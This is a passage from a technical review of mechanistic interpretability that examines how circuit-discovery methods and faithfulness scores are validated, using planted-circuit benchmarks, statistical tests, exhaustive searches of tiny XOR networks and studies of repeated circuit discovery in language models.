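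Their method starts from interchange intervention training. The researcher assigns each variable of the program to a part of the new transformer and runs both on the same input, then replaces one variable's value in both with its value from a second input. Training penalises the transformer whenever its output differs from the program's.

This leaves a loophole, because the training never swaps activations in parts of the transformer that have no variable assigned to them. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, one node of the transformer does so too, and two spare nodes add *x* and −*x*. The spare nodes cancel both in a normal run and when the researcher swaps the first node's value. The transformer passes every check, yet replacing the activation of either spare node changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping activations in the unassigned parts during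 training and penalising any change in the output. They call this method strict interchange intervention training.

Gupta and colleagues then checked the planted circuits by ablating one node at a time. With resampling or mean ablation, only nodes in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, nodes outside it did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation. Their training method may explain the result. It forces nodes outside the circuit to have no effect when their activations vary across the task's inputs, but these nodes can still add a constant that the model relies on. Zero ablation removes this constant, much as it removes the positions in X-Proportion.

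On 16 of these models, ACDC found the planted edges more reliably than a trained mask over nodes. The difference between the two methods had been unclear on circuits found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from a single gradient, did badly. A variant, EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and the normal input, did about as well as ACDC.

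Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such small models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. But the planted models had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every check on the validation data. A method that uses gradients could therefore fail on them and still work on an ordinary model. The benchmark can also include only circuits that training can plant. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports an attempt to add 30 more programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight.

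### Which of two circuits scores higher

Search algorithms use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so better circuits should score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks with published circuits: predicting indirect objects, end dates, acronyms, and parameter names in Python documentation (the docstring task). The first three tasks use GPT-2 small, and the last uses a four-layer transformer without MLPs.

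They started from the known or published circuit and made altered copies of the same size, by removing some of its parts and adding as many from outside. The changes ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. Keeping the size fixed matters, because a larger circuit would tend to reproduce more of the model's behaviour anyway. They then measured two things for every circuit:

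- Faithfulness was the KL divergence from the model's output on 100 prompts, with resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation outside the circuit.
- Behaviour was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the model's own, always with resampling. For end dates, it was the share of answers later than the start date.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the worse behaviour has the better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues call this an objective-level recovery gap, because better searching can't help when the score ranks the wrong circuit higher. With resampling, 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits were misranked on the four published tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the planted ones. With zero ablation, the rate for end dates rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about what random ranking would give.

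They found more misranking among circuits that search algorithms had produced. The table covers the four published tasks and compares only circuits found by the same method for the same task. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the better faithfulness score in a misranked pair. The Edge-SP method trains a mask over edges.

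| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The loss of 11.75 points is by far the largest in the table, and it applies only to pairs of Edge-SP circuits on these four tasks, scored with zero ablation. It also averages only the 42.9% of pairs that were misranked. If the other pairs count as zero loss, the average across all pairs is about 5 points. The same calculation for Edge-SP with resampling gives about a quarter of a point.

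Many of the misrankings are close to ties. Among altered circuits on the published tasks, the median loss with resampling was 1 point. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different sources of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some pairs might well rank in the opposite order on another set of prompts. But 333 of the 2,879 misrankings had a loss of at least 5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Replacing the KL divergence with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities gave similar rates of misranking.

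The high rates for zero and mean ablation need more caution because Geng and colleagues measured behaviour with resampling throughout. The rates therefore partly reflect how differently the ablations rank circuits. X-Proportion gives a reason to expect that difference, but it doesn't establish that resampling is the right standard. In one planted model, the zero-ablation score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered copy, with an average loss of 61 points. The planted circuits in these models don't hold under zero ablation, which makes that result less alarming.

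Geng and colleagues blame context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and they may respond differently when that input is replaced. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement input. To test this, they picked 100 pairs misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the model's normal activations on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

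These results support the explanation for the selected pairs. However, the search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, so a typical restoration might not have worked. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored activations may also carry information the circuit couldn't have computed itself, and concede that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. A good score on their measure of behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is good, although the measure can reveal a bad ranking.

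### Three tests on six circuits

Shi and colleagues used compiled models to check a set of statistical tests, then applied the tests to four circuits from trained models: the circuits for indirect objects and end dates in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit from a two-layer transformer.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model on each input and counts how often the circuit scores higher. If the two are equally good, this should happen about half the time. The circuit fails if there is significant evidence that the true share lies outside 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model will fail, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest will pass.

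In the independence test, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and look for any statistical relationship between the scores of the remaining model and those of the whole model. To judge whether a relationship is real, they shuffle the whole model's scores among the inputs many times and count how often the shuffled scores show a stronger relationship. If this rarely happens, the circuit fails the test, because the remaining model still contains some information about the task.

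The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by comparing each edge of the circuit with edges on randomly added paths. The steps are as follows:

1. Take a random walk through the model's graph from the embeddings to the logits, and add this path to the circuit. It must contain at least one new edge.
2. Choose one of the new edges at random, cut it, and record how much the circuit's score changes on average.
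3. Repeat this with new paths, 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others.
4. Cut the edge under test from the original circuit, and record the change in the same way.
5. Calculate the share of random edges whose effect was smaller. If it is significantly below 90%, the edge is unnecessary.

An edge that has a larger effect than 700 of 1,000 random edges would count as unnecessary. One such edge is enough for the circuit to fail the test, after correcting for the number of edges tested. The method assumes that a random path contributes nothing. If some random paths contribute, perhaps by reconnecting a backup component, the effects of the random edges will be too large for a fair comparison, and useful edges may look unnecessary.

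These are the results, with the figures behind them where Shi and colleagues give them:

| Circuit | Equivalence (how often the circuit beats the model) | Independence (*p*-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion, compiled | pass (always tied) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Reversal, compiled | pass (always tied) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass |
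| Indirect objects | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| End dates | fail (7%) | fail (0.000) | fail |

The compiled circuits pass all three tests, as they should if the tests work, but their pass on equivalence is only nominal. Each circuit matches its model exactly by construction, so neither the circuit nor the model ever scores higher and the test can't be run. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also doubtful. The random edges had almost no effect in that model, so a circuit edge could easily have a larger one, and Shi and colleagues could still remove a few edges without affecting faithfulness. Their appendix also contradicts the main result, since it lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and describes more than half of the docstring edges as insignificant.

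Shi and colleagues followed the original set-up for each circuit, so they used zero ablation for the compiled and induction circuits and corrupted inputs for the other three. The three circuits tested with zero ablation passed the most tests. However, the ablation, the size of the model and the quality of the circuit all vary together, and six circuits are too few to separate their effects. The results therefore don't establish that circuits in simple models are real and those in GPT-2 small are not.

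A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data provide significant evidence against it, so almost any circuit will pass if there is too little data. In the equivalence test with ten inputs, for example, a circuit fails only if it beats the model on at least nine inputs or on at most one. A circuit that beats the model on 80% of all inputs is not equivalent to it, but would still pass about 62% of the time. With 100 inputs, it would almost always fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit's *p*-value of 0.669 therefore means that the test didn't detect any leftover information, though there may have been some.

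By contrast, a circuit can fail because of a trivial difference, since even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough data. No circuit that leaves out most of a trained model is likely to match it exactly, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than whether the circuit passed. On 93% of the inputs, the end-date circuit did no better than the model, which is far from equivalence.

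To see how much the failures of minimality mattered, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits in order of effect, smallest first. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the end-date circuit and about 20% in the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The end-date circuit was already Conmy and colleagues' simplified version of an earlier circuit.

On the indirect object identification task, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, rather than declining steadily. Shi and colleagues link this to the negative name mover heads.

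### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret if we know what a random circuit would score. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until they reached the required number of edges. They drew 100 for each comparison and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. It passes only if there is enough evidence that it meets the 90% standard, so too little data leads to a fail.

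All four published circuits were more faithful than random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits did significantly better than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The circuits for indirect objects and end dates, although far smaller, did better than random circuits with 90% of the edges.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit is very likely to lack something essential. Suppose a task needs 100 particular edges, and each edge of the model has a 90% chance of being in the random circuit. The chance that all 100 are there is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Beating such circuits shows that the published edges were not an arbitrary choice, but not that they are the best choice or that no other circuit of the same size would do equally well. Geng and colleagues' altered copies are a harder comparison, because many share most of their edges with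 the original.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each published circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing the published circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases when the random circuit came from the rest of the model. When the random circuit could include any of the model's edges, this held for every circuit except the docstring circuit.

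Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger, expecting that removing a large enough one would do more damage than removing the published circuit. On the indirect-object and end-date tasks, this never happened. When they ablated using activations from corrupted inputs, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the published circuit. With zero ablation, the pattern disappeared. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the indirect-object circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

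Random controls can also test the search methods. Conmy and colleagues ran their search methods on a trained induction model and on a version with reset weights, which should contain no circuit for the task. All the methods came much closer to the model's output on the trained version. But the mask-training method and a method that ranks heads by gradients also made some progress toward matching the reset model's output, especially with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

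## Counting every explanation in tiny networks

Random and altered circuits are only a sample of the possible alternatives to a published circuit. In a small enough network, researchers can test every alternative. Méloux and colleagues did this to find out whether exactly one explanation meets the usual criteria. If so, that explanation is identifiable. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a single value for each of its parameters.

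Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### A network that computes XOR

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, so it answers 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has only 18 connections, which makes about 262,000 possible sets of edges, few enough to check them all. They first searched for circuits and then for ways to interpret them:

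1. List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one as a separate network, with all other nodes and edges deleted. If it makes no errors, it is a perfect circuit.
3. Go through a perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, look for a threshold that splits its activations into 0s and 1s, and for a logic gate that produces those values from the values of the neurons feeding into it.
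4. If several gates fit, follow up each of them. If none fits, abandon that reading.

They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

In a separate search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its variables. One way to compute XOR is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Suppose a neuron holds the value of "not (A and B)", which is 0 on the input (1, 1) and 1 on (0, 1). If we run the algorithm on (1, 1) but take this value from a run on (0, 1), the answer changes from 0 to 1. Copying the neuron's activation from the network's run on (0, 1) into its run on (1, 1) should therefore change the network's answer in the same way.

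This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as resampling except that an algorithm predicts the result. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of runs for each variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and a mapping from variables to neurons is perfect if they always match. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

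### Two readings of the same neurons

A second XOR network of the same shape had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of its sparsest circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer (*a* and *b*) and two in the second (*c* and *d*). The tables show two of this circuit's 24 readings. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0.

First reading:

| Inputs | *a*: NAND | *b*: NOR | *c*: *a* implies *b* | *d*: *a* or *b* | Output: not *c* |
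|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Second reading:

| Inputs | *a*: NOR | *b*: NAND | *c*: neither *a* nor *b* | *d*: *b* and not *a* | Output: *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

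Neuron *a* can be read as either NAND or NOR because its activation has three levels. It is lowest when both inputs are 1, highest when both are 0, and in between when the inputs differ. A threshold of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the rest and gives NAND, while a threshold of 0.321 separates the highest and gives NOR.

The two readings also differ in which neuron determines the output, which depends only on *c* in the first and only on *d* in the second. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but copy in the activation of *c* from a run on (0, 1). Under the first reading, *c* changes from 1 to 0 and the output becomes 1. Under the second, *c* is 0 in both runs and the output stays 0. At least one reading must be wrong, but the search couldn't show this because it used only activations from ordinary runs.

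Some of the 24 readings differ much less than these two. The truth tables for all 24 contain only six distinct sets of values, and the remaining differences concern combinations that no input produces. In the first table, for example, *c* and *d* are never both 0, so "*d* and not *c*" fits the output as well as "not *c*" does.

The search that started from algorithms also counted near-duplicates. In this network, four of the 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four were "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", which use the same neurons and differ only in which values they label 0 and 1. The other two are related in the same way, and both contain a redundant step. Merging the duplicates leaves two algorithms and six mappings. The location still isn't unique, because two neurons can each hold the value of "A or B".

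### Larger networks, more tasks and smaller circuits

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The reading counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

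Training each network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. Both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. A network that computes more gates may have less spare capacity for alternative routes. In networks trained on a single gate, reducing the training loss to 0.00001 or below slightly lowered the number of algorithms that fitted but not the number of circuits. Adding noise to their training inputs roughly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

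To approach a more realistic case, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They split the network in two, searched only the small final part, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. Each of these forms a circuit for the full network when joined to the whole first part, so the full network has at least 3,209. But this is weak evidence about large networks, because the part they searched was as small as the networks they had searched before.

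Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't single out one explanation, and they argue that one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Equally small explanations can differ in location, as with the two neurons that can hold "A or B". A single circuit can also have several interpretations, and one sparse circuit had 24. In a network like the two-chain model, the sparsest circuit also leaves out a real route.

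### How much the counts depend on the tests

A circuit can easily match XOR by accident. There are only 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, and a circuit passes if its rounded output is correct, even if its output before rounding is quite different from the network's. Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. A language model's behaviour covers far more inputs, which should exclude many accidental matches. In the small networks, performing more tasks with the same weights lowered the number of explanations, while increasing the network's size raised it. Language models perform many tasks but are also vastly larger, and the toy results don't show which effect is stronger.

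Deleting everything outside a circuit before running it is also a form of zero ablation. Different circuits might pass under mean ablation, just as changing the ablation changed the correct circuit for X-Proportion.

The researchers also tested circuits only for faithfulness, not for the other standard criteria of completeness and minimality, so the entire network counts as one of the perfect circuits. Chang and Bergen's definitions would allow only the set of all relevant parts, which might reduce the 85 circuits to one. That circuit could still have many readings, and interventions would be needed to choose among them. Interventions seem to exclude many candidates. Networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained without noise, had an average of 107,000 circuit readings but only about 10 perfect mappings. The two searches covered different candidates, though, so interventions may not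 account for the whole difference.

Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but they ask anyone who believes this to show why. Later studies suggest that it persists. Bayat Makou and colleagues found it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer.

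### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

Interchange interventions come from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is an accurate higher-level description of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

Here *L*ᵢ is the low-level system, such as a network, after an intervention *i*. *H* is the algorithm, ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating should give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't determine where in the network each variable is, so researchers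 also have to assign variables to particular parts.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being the same or different. The algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand in which two neurons represent the first comparison:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

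If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, both neurons are 0, and otherwise one of them is positive. The variable "the first pair is the same" is therefore true exactly when *h*₁ = *h*₂. Earlier researchers couldn't match the variables to separate sets of neurons in a network trained to do the task. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations with a new set of axes.

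Allowing a rotation seems reasonable, but more flexible translations can make an unused part look important. Geiger and colleagues describe a system in which one variable, *D*₁, compares the first pair of objects and another, *D*₂, works out the final answer directly from all four. *D*₁ has no effect on the output. Yet a new variable defined as "*D*₁ equals *D*₂" always matches the comparison of the second pair, and with it the system can be translated exactly into the step-by-step algorithm. In the translated version, setting the first comparison to "same" changes *D*₁ and also rewrites *D*₂ so that it looks only at the second pair. Geiger and colleagues therefore hold that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. They connect this to older arguments by philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who warned that if the rules for matching states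 are loose enough, claims about what a system computes become trivial.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer has some activation that produces each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's steps. Because different inputs produce different activations, the activations identify the input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and map the result to an activation that produces the right answer.

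Their experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that couldn't do the task. They tested Pythia language models on indirect-object sentences, with an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks one. The mapping, itself a neural network, reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried. In the 410-million-parameter model, a mapping with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

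Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting. A mapping they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on others, so testing on new data can expose some false matches. They don't conclude that all mappings should be linear, because networks may store some information in non-linear ways that a linear mapping can miss. However, a flexible mapping can supply a computation that the network doesn't perform.

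Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made a language model appear to use the gender of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are". Their mapping combined two unrelated directions in the activations. One separated masculine from feminine subjects, and the other made a plural verb more likely when they pushed the activations along it. Swapping the combined feature between sentences changed the verb, although gender doesn't determine the choice in English and the model doesn't use it to choose.

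They found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, for a variable that records whether to carry a 1 in two-digit addition. Replacing its value could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts. But removing the two directions the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components might have hidden a larger effect, but the result suggests the model doesn't depend on this feature to add. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

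### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response to the XOR counts is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) relates this to constructive empiricism, the philosophical view that a good theory has to predict what we observe but needn't describe hidden mechanisms accurately. On this view, researchers can use a feature to predict and control a model without claiming that the model really contains it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* also rejects the search for one true way to divide up a network. It recommends judging each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research setting.

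Usefulness can still depend on choosing correctly between incompatible explanations. Someone who wants to change the XOR network's answer needs to know whether to alter *c* or *d*, and the two explanations imply different choices. The problem is more serious when an explanation serves as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on the results of Méloux and colleagues and examines the consequences of non-uniqueness when someone files an explanation rather than just publishing it. It reports that the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable.

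If uniqueness matters, researchers need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest following causal abstraction more fully, so that an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving parts out. They also favour testing an explanation in several independent ways instead of optimising a single score. Such tests would help distinguish the XOR readings, many of which imply different results under intervention. But the tests can require a lot of computation in large networks, and the parasite features passed a causal test despite combining unrelated directions.

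A third possibility is that several explanations can remain valid permanently. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. The analogy fits the formulas that differ only in what they label 0 and 1, because no experiment could distinguish them. But it doesn't fit the two readings in the tables, because copying one activation would show that at least one is wrong.

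Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a definite answer, because they consider explanatory faithfulness, their layer-by-layer standard, well defined. Neither XOR table is very good by this standard, since neuron *a* has three activation levels and each table merges two of them. An account in which *a* represents the number of inputs that are 1 would fit better, but the search by Méloux and colleagues allowed only two values per neuron.

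Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism to argue that researchers can find the right explanation. The original argument holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, whose success on new data suggests that their internal structure corresponds to something real. They then apply it to explanations. If an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations also behave as representations under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the network's own mechanism.

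The XOR counts show why the second step needs such demanding conditions. All 24 readings of the sparse circuit fit its neurons in ordinary runs, yet they contradict one another, so a reading can fit those runs without being true. The argument also supports the claim that a successful explanation is roughly true more strongly than it supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the network's own explanation is unique, since several different accounts could each be roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a researcher depends on theoretical assumptions and goals, so two researchers could reasonably describe the same mechanism in different ways.

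## Repeated discovery: different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers could list every explanation of the XOR networks because those networks have only 18 connections. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so researchers run a search many times, changing something between runs, and compare the resulting circuits by structural overlap and functional transfer. They usually measure structural overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. Functional transfer is how well a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another.

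### Common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word. The same rule works for any words, common or rare.

They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. In each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each condition, which gave 75 circuits. They used resampling throughout and one pruning threshold per model. The last column shows the accuracy of only the edges the search found in all five conditions.

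| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Accuracy of the common edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% | 30% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% | 62% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% | 51% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% | 12% |

Circuits from different bands overlap only 1 to 3 percentage points less than circuits from the same band. Repeating the search on new prompts from the same band produces most of the structural difference. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits look adapted to particular words but don't behave that way.

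The edges common to all five conditions perform poorly on their own in the largest model. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M parameters. The smaller set may fail because it leaves out steps for which each search happened to select a different edge.

Another test added "band-specific" edges to the strict core. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the edges' own band and 73.3 points on the others. In all five models, the gains match the gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added sets probably included every edge outside the core. If so, the test largely repeats the comparison in the table.

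Transfer was also unequal in the two directions, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were slightly larger. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where circuit size didn't depend on frequency in the same way. The circuits again transferred well, but the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

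To compare the computations more directly, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another. In the models above 70M, the output matched the first run's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the swap worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, for example), where the stream may already contain the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the model represents the final answer in the same format for both bands, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

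### Keeping all of a node's edges

Whether researchers can see these differences depends on how strictly they test the circuits. An edge-level test keeps only the chosen edges, while a source-level test also keeps every other edge that leaves the nodes where those edges start.

In the 1.4B model, the strict core scores about 12% in an edge-level test and about 97% in a source-level test, a difference of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the 70M model. A researcher using the source-level test on the 1.4B model would conclude that the core was nearly the whole mechanism, although most of the score came from edges outside it. The full circuits already scored 88% or more in the models above 70M, so the source-level test could inflate their scores much less.

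### A task with two mechanisms

Good transfer means little if the method would have found it anyway. To check whether it would, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and give the token that followed it. Under the second, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different answers.

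Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, knocking out the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and knocking out the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the rules relied on different parts of the model.

The search detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9% on average and worked almost perfectly on new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, compared with the 14.1% expected from their sizes alone. They scored 57.7% when tested on the other rule, while guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50%.

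This makes it unlikely that the copying circuits transfer merely because the method can't find differences. But this case is easy because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms that use different heads in the same layers might be harder to tell apart.

### Thousands of analytic choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale studied the effect of the researcher's decisions. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of the same model.

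Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits that identify indirect objects, using different combinations of search objectives, ablations, corrupted inputs, scores, size thresholds, prompt variants and random samples of prompts. Every option came from published code. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then summarised each circuit by where in the model most of it lies and how many components it uses, such as "early layers, distributed".

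The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

Much of this variation comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000. The Jaccard index of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one can't exceed 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. In 47% of all pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their Jaccard index to 4%. The two most common statements don't necessarily conflict, because a model's few strongest edges could be in late layers while most of its weaker ones are in early layers.

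Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs. With size left in the statement, the figure was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The comparison varies with the number of edges:

| Edges | Discovered circuits | Pairs of discovered circuits that differ | Pairs of random circuits that differ |
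|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every component, so they all lead to the same statement. Only the comparison among smaller circuits shows that the searches found something more consistent than chance.

Pairs of 10-edge circuits account for about 87% of the same-size pairs that differ. At this size, circuits chose the right name only about 51% of the time, so most of the remaining disagreement is between circuits that can't do the task. The scoring may explain why these circuits appear. About half of the 7,561 combinations used comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much the model loses when the circuit is removed, and removing a few edges can break a behaviour that those edges can't produce on their own. Circuits with 1,000 edges still disagreed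 in half of the pairs.

### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Mahale rejects phantom specialisation as an explanation of these results. If the searches were picking among equivalent circuits, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Mahale tested this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

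On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of the sentences. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed on about 59.7%, so κ is only 0.015. κ stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%.

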